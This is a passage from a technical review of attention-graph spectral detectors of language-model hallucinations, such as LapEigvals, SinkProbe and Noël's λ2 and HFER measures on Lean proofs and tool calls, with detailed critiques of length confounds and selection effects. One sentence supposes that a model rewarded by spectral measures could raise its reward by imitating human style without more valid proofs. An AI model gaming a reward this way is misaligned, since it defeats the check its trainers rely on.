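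This comparison favours the eigenvalues because the test counted each of the ten as a separate example, which gave it ten times as much data for the Laplacian as for AttentionScore. More data lowers p-values even if the difference between the groups is no larger.

The detector itself is a trained classifier:

1. The model answers a question, and the software stores the attention matrix of every head, covering both prompt and answer.
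2. For each head, it keeps the k largest eigenvalues. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so k = 100 gives 102,400 numbers per answer.
3. Principal component analysis compresses these to 512 numbers.
4. A logistic regression, trained on 80% of the answers, predicts whether an answer is a hallucination.

Binkowski and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and they dropped the cases it labelled unclear. They used six question-answering datasets with 817 to 10,000 questions each and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5.

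The table gives the AUROC on the remaining 20% of answers for Llama 3.1 8B. AttnLogDet passes each head's AttentionScore value to a classifier as a separate input. AttnEigvals uses the largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself, which are the largest attention weights from a token to the same token.

| Dataset | AttentionScore (no training) | AttnLogDet | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
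| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

LapEigvals had the best score in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but most of the improvement comes from training a classifier on separate heads. In this table, that step raises the average score from 0.54 to 0.80 using self-attention alone, and the Laplacian eigenvalues raise it to 0.84.

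The choice of k may also have helped LapEigvals. Binkowski and colleagues tried five values and kept the best. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they probably chose k on the test set. AttnLogDet has no k to tune. The effect should be small, because on TriviaQA LapEigvals with k = 5 already beat AttnEigvals with k = 100.

The TruthfulQA results are the least reliable. The dataset has 817 questions, so at most about 650 answers are available to train a classifier with 512 inputs. The AttnEigvals classifier for Phi-3.5 reached 0.998 on its training data but 0.802 on the test data.

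LapEigvals was stable across four prompts, with an AUROC of 0.882 to 0.895 on TriviaQA. To test transfer, Binkowski and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and applied it to another. LapEigvals lost about as much accuracy as the baselines, and it still had the highest AUROC on every test dataset except TruthfulQA, where all the methods transferred poorly. A trained classifier won't work on a model with a different number of heads, because its inputs would no longer match.

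### The same eigenvalues as sink scores

Each LapEigvals eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-attention. In their 2026 paper on sinks, Binkowski and colleagues introduced SinkProbe, which omits the subtraction and gives the k largest sink scores from each head to the same kind of classifier. They compared it with six other attention-based methods on seven datasets and four models, using five-fold cross-validation. SinkProbe had the best AUROC in 23 of the 28 dataset-model combinations.

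The results for the largest model, Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion parameters, are typical. The table also includes the Lookback Lens detector. GSM8K and UMWP contain math word problems.

| Dataset | SinkProbe | LapEigvals | LookbackLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
| HaluEval | 0.849 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| NQ-Open | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.782 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.866 |
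| TruthfulQA | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.804 |
| UMWP | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.866 |

SinkProbe leads LapEigvals by about 0.02 on average across all four models. Its lead over the best competing method is usually around 1%, which is often less than the variation between the five parts of the data. The ranking is therefore less informative than the finding that subtracting self-attention does not help. If the Laplacian captured something about connectivity that plain sink scores miss, LapEigvals should have done better than SinkProbe.

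SinkProbe probably leads partly because it keeps the first token, which often drops out of the LapEigvals features. Binkowski and colleagues found that the highest sink score in a head almost always belongs to a token in the prompt, typically the marker that opens the text. Performance rose most as k increased from 2 to 5.

Lower-ranked sink scores more often belong to tokens in the generated answer, especially on GSM8K. Some of these tokens may not be sinks at all. A token's score is an average over the tokens that can attend to it, and very few can attend to a token near the end of the text. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, each token after the first puts half its attention on the first token and half on itself. The first token has a sink score of 0.505. The last token can only receive attention from itself, so its score is 0.5. The three tokens before it have scores of 0.25, 0.17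 and 0.125. The last four tokens therefore have four of the five highest scores, although no other token attends to them.

Binkowski and colleagues also suggest that the classifier relies on sinks with large value vectors, which change the hidden states more than an ordinary sink does. As indirect evidence, they compared the size of the heads' outputs between hallucinated and correct answers for the tokens that mattered to the classifier. In Llama 3.2 3B, this difference peaked in the same middle layers as the classifier's weights, though the two diverged in some other layers. However, a head's output can be large simply because its attention is concentrated, since averaging many different value vectors partly cancels them out. Binkowski and colleagues point out that sink scores are correlated with hallucinations but have not been shown to cause them.

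If hallucinations do come with stronger sinks, that counts against the bottleneck hypothesis, since strong sinks raise both λ2 and conductance.

### Using the whole spectrum

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, argues that a few selected eigenvalues waste most of the information in the spectrum. The method, Free-Energy Signatures, averages the heads of a layer, symmetrises the result and uses every eigenvalue of D − W. It borrows formulas from physics that treat the eigenvalues as energy levels:

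Z(β) = Σ_k exp(−βλ_k) and F(β) = −ln Z(β) / β

Z is the partition function and F the free energy. When the parameter β is large, only eigenvalues near zero contribute to Z, so Z approaches the number of separate pieces in the graph. At β = 20, the four-token sink head from earlier, with eigenvalues 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, has Z = 1.01. The head that splits into two separate pairs has eigenvalues 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and Z = 2.00 at the same β.

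Khazem calculates F, an entropy and a heat capacity at each of 20 values of β. The entropy and heat capacity describe how widely the eigenvalues are spread at each scale. The spectral form factor adds 30 numbers that describe how regularly the eigenvalues are spaced. The resulting 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers, are the inputs to a logistic regression.

At small β, every term in Z is close to 1, so Z is close to the number of tokens and the entropy is close to the logarithm of that number. These features therefore give a classifier the length of the text almost directly. Unless the comparison holds length fixed, a better score than LapEigvals does not show that the shape of the spectrum matters.

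Across six models and six benchmarks, the AUROC of Khazem's method was on average 0.065 higher than that of LapEigvals and 0.024 higher than that of a classifier using the four measures from *Geometry of Reason* (λ2, HFER, smoothness and spectral entropy). Khazem's introduction describes the 0.065 as the gain over the strongest spectral baseline, but by these figures the four-measure classifier is the strongest baseline. That classifier also uses the hidden states, so the comparison is not purely between spectra.

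Khazem illustrates the method with 200 true and 200 hallucinated HaluEval items in Llama 3 8B. The hallucinated items have more weight at small eigenvalues. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, but so would longer texts, because Z is a sum with one term per token.

A second version of the detector needs no training. It measures how much the eigenvalue spacing differs from that of a random symmetric matrix, in which neighbouring eigenvalues tend not to be very close together. Its mean AUROC was 0.71, but it needs some labelled data to determine whether a high or low score indicates a hallucination.

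The direction of the difference between correct and hallucinated answers is a problem for Khazem's interpretation that correct answers have spectra like those of random symmetric matrices and hallucinated ones do not. The theoretical section describes a "sign flip" on mathematics benchmarks, where valid reasoning is closer to the random-matrix reference. If those benchmarks are the exception, valid answers must be further from the reference on the other benchmarks, which contradicts the general claim.

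Khazem also proves a lower bound on the detector's AUROC. For the separations measured in the experiments, the bound is at most 0.31, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### The eigenvalues without a trained classifier

Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, used the LapEigvals features differently. For each prompt, they sampled 50 further answers at ten temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. They then measured how far the original answer's features were from those of the samples at each temperature. They treated a distance that falls and then rises sharply as a sign of hallucination. The procedure needs no labels and works with any features.

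On MUCH, a multilingual benchmark, the LapEigvals features had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the model, the number of eigenvalues and the distance measure. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, their AUROC was 0.512, while an established method that compares the meaning of the sampled texts reached 0.828 on the same data.

This is weak evidence about the eigenvalues themselves, because the procedure also did poorly with other features on TriviaQA. Hidden states scored 0.50–0.52 and raw attention 0.587, although another method based on hidden states reached 0.794. Still, LapEigvals has so far scored highly only with a classifier trained on labelled examples from the same model. Such a classifier will use any difference between the two groups of answers, including their length.

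### How much length alone can predict

*Self-Attention as Transport* measured how well the length of an answer predicts whether it is false. On HaluEval, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.96. The figure was lower for MedHallu, at 0.74, and close to guessing for TruthfulQA, at 0.56. In HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are false, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter.

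Many attention measures vary with text length. In GPT-2, for example, λ2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length. The largest eigenvalues in LapEigvals also vary with length, although Binkowski and colleagues intended its averaging to make the features independent of it. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the tenth largest eigenvalue is −0.024 in a text of 20 tokens and −0.0001 in a text of 200, so a classifier could use this feature to tell short texts from long ones.

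The LapEigvals score of 0.874 on HaluEval is not directly comparable with the 0.96 for length. The 0.96 applies to the true and false answers that come with the benchmark, while LapEigvals classified answers that the models wrote themselves. Length may be a much weaker predictor for the models' answers.

Response length is probably relevant, though. According to *Self-Attention as Transport*, the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Progress* showed that simple length rules can match complex hallucination detectors under standard automatic grading. All five LapEigvals authors also co-wrote that paper. LapEigvals uses a language model as judge, which may reduce the problem, but neither LapEigvals nor SinkProbe includes response length as a baseline.

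### Length-controlled AUROC

To separate the two effects, *Self-Attention as Transport* compares only answers of similar length:

1. Sort the answers by their number of tokens, leaving out the prompt, and divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers.
2. Use the smallest number of bins for which every bin has at least 25 pairs of one true and one false answer, and for which the rank correlation between score and length within each bin is below 0.10 in size.
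3. Within each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction.
4. Calculate the AUROC within each bin from what remains.
5. Average the results, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

Suppose there are 100 short answers, of which 10 are false, and 100 long ones, of which 90 are false. A detector that only distinguishes short from long has a raw AUROC of 0.90. It gives every answer within a length bin the same score, so its length-controlled AUROC is 0.5. A detector that can separate true from false answers of the same length keeps its AUROC when length is controlled.

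Comparing answers only within length bins discards most of the data. In this example, only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs of a true and a false answer fall in the same bin. On HaluEval, the shortest and longest bins contain almost no such pairs, so the result depends mainly on answers of medium length. The minimum of 25 pairs is also a weak safeguard, since a single false answer and 25 true ones would satisfy it.

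As with the results for G, the labels determine the direction of each score, because a feature may be high for hallucinations in one dataset and low in another. The figures therefore show only whether a feature helps distinguish hallucinations. A working detector would first need labelled examples to find the direction, and *Self-Attention as Transport* estimates that 50 to 100 are enough.

Controlling for length lowered raw AUROCs by up to 0.28. The paper gives the remaining signal as 0.62–0.84, but its full results range from 0.53 to 0.84, and only 15 of the 45 values for conductance and σ2 reach 0.62. The best single feature was how much σ2 varies across heads and layers:

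| Model | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Flan-T5, attention to the encoder | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The highest values are all on HaluEval, the benchmark where the effect of length is hardest to remove. On TruthfulQA, no conductance or σ2 feature exceeds 0.61. The paper interprets this as a sign that TruthfulQA's false answers come from gaps in knowledge rather than faulty attention, but acknowledges that the answers, with a median length of 10 tokens, may just be too short.

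Results are similar for newer models. For five models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Llama 3.1 families, the main features scored 0.66–0.79 on HaluEval and lower on TruthfulQA and MedHallu. A classifier combining conductance and σ2 in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu.

After controlling for text length, LLM-Check's hidden-state features were the best or tied for best in 7 of the 11 combinations where the comparison was possible, scoring 0.62–0.72. Attention graphs are therefore still not the best source of information.

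The σ2 feature also measures differences between heads rather than bottlenecks within them, so it could be high in a model whose heads are well connected on average. In Pythia-160M on HaluEval, the average over the quarter of heads with the highest conductance scored 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the quarter with the lowest. If bottlenecks were the cause, the heads with the lowest conductance should have separated the answers best, because they have the worst bottlenecks.

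### Holding attention received fixed

A second set of controls tests whether the measures depend on which tokens attend to which, or only on how much attention each token receives. For each text, *Self-Attention as Transport* generates random attention matrices that keep certain properties of the real one and calculates their conductance and σ2. It then calculates how many standard deviations the real value is from the random average, and computes the AUROC of these adjusted scores.

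When the random matrices kept only the entropy of the attention weights, the adjusted AUROC for conductance on HaluEval was between 0.75 and 0.97, similar to the raw AUROC. The signal is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of estimating conductance on small graphs.

When the random matrices kept each token's total attention received, the AUROC of conductance fell to 0.51–0.57, while that of σ2 stayed at 0.72–0.80. In the tested models, almost all of conductance's signal for detection therefore came from how much attention each token received, although in general conductance, like σ2, depends on more than these totals.

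This fits with the success of SinkProbe, whose features are averages of these totals. Classifiers built on conductance, on LapEigvals and on sink scores may all be detecting the same change in how much attention a few tokens receive.

*Self-Attention as Transport* argues that the result doesn't weaken conductance as a measure, because concentrated attention produces the bottlenecks. That can be true for some patterns, but not when attention concentrates on a single sink.

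The σ2 result is the best evidence that graph structure matters beyond attention received. It is less certain than the length-controlled figures because the adjusted scores are not controlled for length. The paper relies instead on a test that found no significant difference between length quartiles, which is weaker evidence than showing that the signal remains among answers of equal length.

### The reversal between benchmarks

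In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers have much lower average conductance than true answers on HaluEval (d = −2.6) and slightly higher average conductance on MedHallu (d = +0.3). *Self-Attention as Transport* takes this as evidence of two kinds of failure, with attention too concentrated in HaluEval's hallucinations and too diffuse in MedHallu's. When the researchers sorted the answers into thirds by conductance, the lowest third contained 47.5% of HaluEval's hallucinations on average, and the highest third contained 45.1% of MedHallu's. TruthfulQA's hallucinations were spread evenly across the thirds.

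Text length is a simpler explanation. False answers are longer than true ones in HaluEval, with a correlation of +0.70 between length and falsehood, but shorter in MedHallu, with a correlation of −0.21. In heads that attend locally, conductance falls as the text gets longer. Pythia-160M has many heads with low conductance, so its average probably falls with length too. Hallucinated answers would then have much lower conductance on HaluEval and slightly higher on MedHallu, even if the model processed true and false statements the same way.

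The size of the HaluEval effect supports this. For two bell-shaped distributions, a d of 2.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97. Conductance has that same raw AUROC in this model, and length alone reaches 0.96. Mean attention entropy has a d of only 0.04 on the same benchmark, so not every attention statistic follows length this closely. But the reported effect sizes don't control for length, so they can't show that the reversal is due to anything other than length.

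The length-controlled scores in *Self-Attention as Transport* can't confirm the reversal, because they are calculated in whichever direction gives the higher value. The paper nonetheless describes the reversal as confirmed under length control. Within single benchmarks, the direction was the same across length bins in only 7 of 12 model-dataset combinations. A detector based on conductance would therefore often need different rules for short and long answers, even on one type of question.

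### What is left of the bottleneck hypothesis

In these experiments, low conductance is a sign of hallucination on HaluEval, where text length could produce most of the signal, but not on MedHallu or TruthfulQA. The part of the signal that comes from conductance depends almost entirely on how much attention each token receives. Bottlenecks could still contribute to hallucination in particular tasks, for example if a model fails to use a passage it has been given, but none of these studies tests that directly.

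The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that attention patterns differ between true and false answers even among answers of similar length. The difference is modest for most models and benchmarks, and its cause is unknown.

Even this claim is limited to supplied text, because *Self-Attention as Transport* uses forced scoring, in which the model processes the benchmark's answers and generates none itself. When a model that has stored the correct answer is given a false one, its attention could reflect that the text is unexpected or contradicts what it has stored, rather than the process that makes a model produce a false answer. The true and false answers in a benchmark can also differ in wording and style, and controlling for length doesn't remove these differences. Forced scoring therefore can't show whether a detector would catch a model's own mistakes, or whether a change in attention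 comes before or after the mistake.

LapEigvals and SinkProbe avoid this problem because they record attention while the model writes its own answers. *Self-Attention as Transport* did not run LapEigvals under its length control, on the grounds that its theoretical argument applies to LapEigvals however well the method performs. The two approaches would be easy to combine, because token counts are already available for every answer in the LapEigvals datasets. One could train a classifier on length alone and then recalculate the AUROC of both methods within length bins.

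## Training-free tests of statements, proofs and tool calls

Detectors such as LapEigvals need a classifier trained on labelled answers. Noël proposes a simpler test, which computes a spectral measure at one layer and compares it with a threshold. Noël calls it training-free because it has no learned weights. However, the user must still choose the measure, the layer, the threshold and whether high or low values indicate an error, and most published experiments use labelled examples to make these choices.

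### True and false statements

Noël's 2025 framework for detecting hallucinations uses λ2 from the final layer. The detector subtracts the average λ2 of factual statements from a statement's λ2, divides by the standard deviation for factual statements, and flags the statement if the result exceeds a threshold. Noël optimised a separate threshold for each subject area. On 80 statements, 30 of them hallucinations, the detector classified 71 correctly (88.75%). A baseline using perplexity classified 60 correctly, and one that compares repeated answers classified 52 correctly. Labelling every statement factual would be correct for 50.

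This rule's strong performance is hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. The table gives the mean final-layer λ2 for factual statements and for what Noël calls semantic hallucinations. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

| Model | Factual statements | Semantic hallucinations | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.42 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
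| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.20 | −2.35 |

The detector flags statements with a high λ2, but false statements have a higher λ2 than true ones only in GPT-2, where the effect is small. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same rule would miss most false statements. If λ2 is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, GPT-2's effect size (g = 0.42) lets a single threshold correctly classify about 64% of a sample with 50 true and 30 false statements. Qwen's effect size would allow about 89%, but only if the rule flagged low values.

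Separate thresholds can help if λ2 depends on the subject, but they also make it easier to fit a small sample by chance. If the 80 statements covered eight subjects, for example, each threshold would sort only about ten statements.

Noël interprets the rise in λ2 in GPT-2 as overly strong coherence imposed on false content, and the fall in Qwen as a collapse in connectivity. Together, these interpretations allow a change in either direction to count as a sign of error, and the theory doesn't predict which way λ2 will move in a new model.

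### Lean proofs in seven models

*Geometry of Reason*, also by Noël and presented at ICML 2026, applies the idea to mathematical proofs. It uses MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems stated in Lean's formal language. The original data had 154 valid proofs by humans and 300 invalid proofs by language models. Noël ran every proof through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and computed λ2, Dirichlet energy, HFER, smoothness and spectral entropy in each layer.

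In this experiment from *Geometry of Reason*, the models only read finished proofs, so the measures describe how a model reads a proof rather than how it produces one. The paper's lay summary, however, describes attention when a model "works through a valid mathematical proof".

The table gives the measure and layer the paper highlights for each model. Layers are numbered from 0. Accuracy is for the best rule that combines two measures. The last column counts the proofs the paper relabelled from invalid to valid.

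| Model | Measure | d | Accuracy | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | λ2, layer 0 | 3.02 | 95.6% | 51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 | 94.9% | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 | 94.1% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 94.5% | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 | 89.9% | 33 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 93.8% | 51 |
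| Mistral 7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 86.1% | 36 |

A single measure does almost as well. Its lowest accuracy is 85.9%, for Mistral. After the relabelling, always answering "invalid" would be right about 57% of the time.

These accuracies are too optimistic, because the rules were chosen on the same proofs they were then used to classify. The paper also reports two stricter tests. In the held-out test, the threshold was chosen on one part of the data and tested on another, and accuracy ranged from 73.6% for Mistral to 83.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and threshold without using the test proofs, gave 82.8–85.9%. The held-out test used only about 90 proofs, so its results could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

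The paper attributes the gap between the optimistic and the nested figures to calibration, not overfitting, because the classifier has only one parameter. But choosing the best of the 160 combinations of measure and layer in a 32-layer model is also a form of fitting.

A threshold from one model doesn't work on another, where accuracy drops to about 50%. The paper estimates that each new model needs about 50 labelled examples.

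Labelled data are needed even to find the direction of the effect. The paper states that valid proofs have lower HFER and higher entropy, smoothness and λ2 in all models. Its tables support this for HFER but not for entropy or smoothness. In Llama 3.2 3B, valid proofs have lower entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) and higher entropy in layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Smoothness is higher for valid proofs in Phi-3.5-mini but lower in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, where it averages 0.977 for valid proofs and 1.005 for invalid ones, although smoothness cannot exceed 1 under the paper's formula.

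The paper also argues that smoothness works better than HFER in Mistral because of the model's sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. No other model in the study has this limit. However, the window excludes nothing in a text shorter than 4,096 tokens, and the paper puts typical proofs below 1,000. The window could still have shaped the model during training, but smoothness is also the best measure in Phi-3.5-mini, which the paper lists as having full attention.

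### Validity or authorship

In the original data, every valid proof was written by a human and every invalid one by a model, so the data cannot distinguish a detector of validity from a detector of human authorship. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two groups differed significantly on 156 of the 160 combinations of measure and layer. The paper treats this as evidence that the effect is robust, but two groups of texts that differ in vocabulary, style or length would probably also differ on nearly every measure.

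The results from layer 0 suggest that surface features matter a great deal. In Llama 3.2 1B, λ2 there averages 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones (the first figure is above the causal ceiling, so it probably comes from a normalised Laplacian). Attention in the first layer depends only on the tokens in a text and their positions, because no earlier attention step has combined them. It cannot yet reflect whether one step of the proof follows from another, but the difference between valid and invalid proofs is as large as in any later layer of this model. HFER in layer 0 also separates the two groups in all three Llama models, with a d of 2.9 to 3.0.

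Simple attention statistics also reflect authorship. Measures of attention concentration, such as entropy, separated human-written from model-written proofs with a d of 1.36 to 1.76 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a small comparison of valid and invalid proofs all written by models, |d| was at most 0.16.

### Relabelling and "Platonic validity"

Lean can reject a sound proof for technical reasons, such as a timeout or a missing import. *Geometry of Reason* therefore distinguishes compiler validity (Lean accepts the proof) from "Platonic validity" (the reasoning is logically coherent), and argues that the spectral measures track Platonic validity.

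Its example is a proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The whole proof is the command `norm_num`, which tells Lean to do the arithmetic. Lean ran out of time, but the statement is true and the spectral method classified the proof as valid.

The distinction is reasonable, and labelling this proof "invalid" would be misleading. The problem is that the paper looked for such cases among the rejected proofs that the method had classified as valid, and moved them to the valid group. For each model, the number of relabelled proofs equals the number of rejected proofs that the method had classified as valid, which suggests that the paper relabelled all of them to match the method.

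The labels also depend on which model processed the proofs, although a proof's soundness can't depend on the model. The paper relabelled 51 proofs for Llama 3.2 1B and 33 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Relabelling proofs this way raises both accuracy and effect size. With the thresholds unchanged, moving the relabelled proofs back would lower accuracy by at most 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. If a measure carried no information about validity and its scores followed a bell curve, moving the 39 most valid-looking of 300 invalid proofs into a group of 154 valid ones would by itself produce a d of about 0.6. Relabelling therefore can't explain a d of 3, but it can add to it.

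The paper supports the new labels with a manual audit of 51 proofs, which had a κ of 0.82 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Since 51 is also the largest number of proofs relabelled for any model, the audit probably covered only proofs that the method had classified as valid. If so, it can't show how many of the other rejected proofs are also sound. To find out, an auditor would need to judge a random sample of all rejected proofs without knowing their spectral scores.

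The remainder example suggests a more direct test. The same one-word proof would be invalid for the false statement that 2003 leaves a remainder of 2. The two texts differ in a single character, so author, style and length are the same. If the spectral measures reliably distinguished the valid text from the invalid one in many such pairs, that would be good evidence that they depend on validity.

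### Noël's controls

Noël ran a somewhat similar experiment in *Geometry of Reason*, making 40 corrupted versions of human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In Llama 3.2 1B, final-layer HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10), and all eight combinations of measure and layer tested got significantly worse. Authorship can't explain this result, so it is the paper's best evidence that validity itself has some effect.

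However, the effect is much smaller than in the main experiment. Model-written invalid proofs average 0.450 on the same measure, and corrupting human proofs moves their average only about 40% of the way to that value. With two groups of equal size, a d of 1.10 allows an accuracy of about 71%, compared with 93% for a d of 3.

Even the smaller effect may not come from logic, since deleting steps also shortens the proof and a wrong lemma adds words that don't fit the context. Separating these effects from validity would also require edits that keep the proof valid, such as removing a redundant step or replacing a lemma with an equivalent one.

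A second control compares 16 model-written proofs that Lean rejected for technical reasons with 16 that contain real logical errors. Of the measures tested, only final-layer λ2 differs significantly between the groups (d = 1.30, p = 0.002). The paper rightly calls this suggestive but not definitive, since with samples this small the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1. The difference would remain significant after correction for testing five measures in one layer, but not for testing them in every layer. If the 16 proofs rejected for technical reasons came from the relabelled set, the spectral method had also helped to select them.

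To rule out length as an explanation, the paper divided the proofs into five groups by length and found an accuracy of 87–100% in each. These accuracies mean little without the share of valid proofs in each group. If 90% of the shortest proofs were invalid, calling them all invalid would be 90% accurate. The length-controlled AUROC described earlier would avoid this problem.

### Informal mathematics and proof search

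Noël also tested Llama 3.2 1B on 227 solutions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems with reasoning in ordinary language. The best measure was λ2 in layer 14, with a d of 0.78. One threshold classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, but 174 of the 227 were invalid, so always answering "invalid" would score 76.6%, just one solution fewer.

On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, the threshold reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is real but modest, and probably a little overstated, because the paper chose λ2 and layer 14 after finding that HFER, the usual choice for Lean proofs, was no longer the best measure.

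The paper describes the results on the full set as "inverse overfitting", because two trained classifiers scored only 69.6% and 74.5%. Both did worse than always answering "invalid", so beating them is weak evidence for the threshold.

Reranking is a more useful test. When a model writes 16 attempts at a proof, HFER can help choose which one to submit. According to the paper's abstract, this improved the success rate by 4.4–6.6%. All 16 attempts come from the same model and address the same problem, so the gain can't come from distinguishing human-written proofs from model-written ones. It could still come from length or style, for example if shorter attempts succeed more often. Ranking the attempts by length would be an easy way to check whether length explains the gain.

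A version of *Geometry of Reason* presented at ICLR 2026 suggests using the spectral measures as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. If the measures respond partly to style, a model could raise its reward by writing proofs that look more human without making them more valid. For formal proofs, Lean already checks validity regardless of style, so the spectral measures would mainly save time.

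### Switching off induction heads

The abstract of *Geometry of Reason* states that causal ablation traces the signature to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. An earlier version of the paper describes the experiment, but the main text of the ICML version no longer does. Noël identified the strongest induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B and set their query projections to zero. When he ran the model on valid proofs, λ2 rose in layers 4 to 10.

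The paper interprets this rise as a loss of connectivity, although by its own definition a higher λ2 means a better-connected graph. It also describes a high λ2 as typical of valid proofs, so by this measure switching off the induction heads made the attention graph more like that of a valid proof.

There is also a mechanical reason to expect the rise. If a head's queries are all zero, its scores are too, and the softmax spreads each token's attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. For D − W, this pattern has a λ2 of 1/2, close to the maximum for a causal model. Zeroing the queries of almost any selective head would therefore tend to raise λ2, whether or not the head is involved in reasoning. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the rise is specific to induction heads.

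The experiment shows at most that certain heads affect the measures. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether making attention smoother would lead a model to reason correctly.

### Tool calls

AI agents act by writing function calls that other software executes. A correctly formatted call can still contain a wrong value or name a function that doesn't exist. In a 2026 study, Noël applied the spectral measures to such errors in three models, using 1,000 calls per model from the Glaive function-calling dataset. Additional runs used calls about finance.

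The study emphasises recall, the share of wrong calls that the detector catches. A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall has to be read together with precision, the share of flagged calls that are wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from Noël's counts.

| Model and domain | Measures | Wrong calls | Recall | Precision | Correct calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
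| Llama 3.1 8B, general | Smoothness, layer 26 | 21.7% | 98.2% | 23.6% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B, general | Entropy, layer 3 | 20.7% | 94.7% | 22.0% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general | Smoothness, layer 7 | 20.0% | 78.0% | 40.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | Five measures | 21.7% | 97.7% | 34.0% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, general | Five measures | 20.7% | 82.1% | 60.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | Three measures | 61.3% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 32% |

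Noël calls the first result near-perfect detection and concludes that Llama's errors are "spectrally catastrophic". The detector caught 213 of 217 wrong calls, but it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging 900 calls at random would catch about 195 of the wrong ones. The measure's AUROC is 0.541, barely better than guessing.

In an appendix to the same study, Noël calls perplexity a trivial detector for this reason. In Qwen, perplexity had a recall of 99–100%, but its precision only equalled the share of wrong calls. The single-measure results for Llama and Mistral are only slightly better.

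Noël chose the direction of the spectral measures from labelled data, so a fair comparison should do the same for perplexity. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.28 for Qwen on general calls, which means that wrong calls tend to have lower perplexity than correct ones. Treating lower perplexity as the sign of a wrong call gives 0.72. The best single spectral measure then leads by 0.812 to 0.72 for Qwen, 0.804 to 0.79 for Mistral and 0.696 to 0.67 for Llama on finance.

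Combining measures works better. The five-measure rule for Mistral has an AUROC of 0.900 and flags only 14% of correct calls. Some of this performance may be due to selection. Four measures in each of 32 layers allow about 265 million combinations of five, and the best combination found on 1,000 calls will usually do worse on new calls.

The detector's 81.0% precision for Llama on finance depends heavily on how often the model was wrong there. With the same recall and false positive rate on the general set, its precision would be about 43%.

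Noël attributes the results to attention turning into noise when a model hallucinates, which raises spectral entropy in all the models tested. *Geometry of Reason* instead lists high entropy as a sign of valid reasoning. Both patterns could be real, since proofs and tool calls are different tasks, but in that case high entropy can't be a general sign of error.

### Comparison with hidden-state probes

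In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared spectral detectors with a classifier that uses the model's hidden states. The comparison is not independent, because Noël is the first author, but the team included advocates of both approaches, since the co-authors, from Amazon and OpenAI, had helped develop the hidden-state method.

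The study covers seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 750 to 1,000 tool calls per model. The three main detectors, a hidden-state probe and two spectral classifiers, are all trained. The probe uses the function name, the argument values and the symbol that closes the call. One spectral classifier uses five measures from each layer, and the other uses statistics summarising how each measure changes across layers. The study kept calls with the same correct answer in the same data split, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising answers. The table gives the AUROC.

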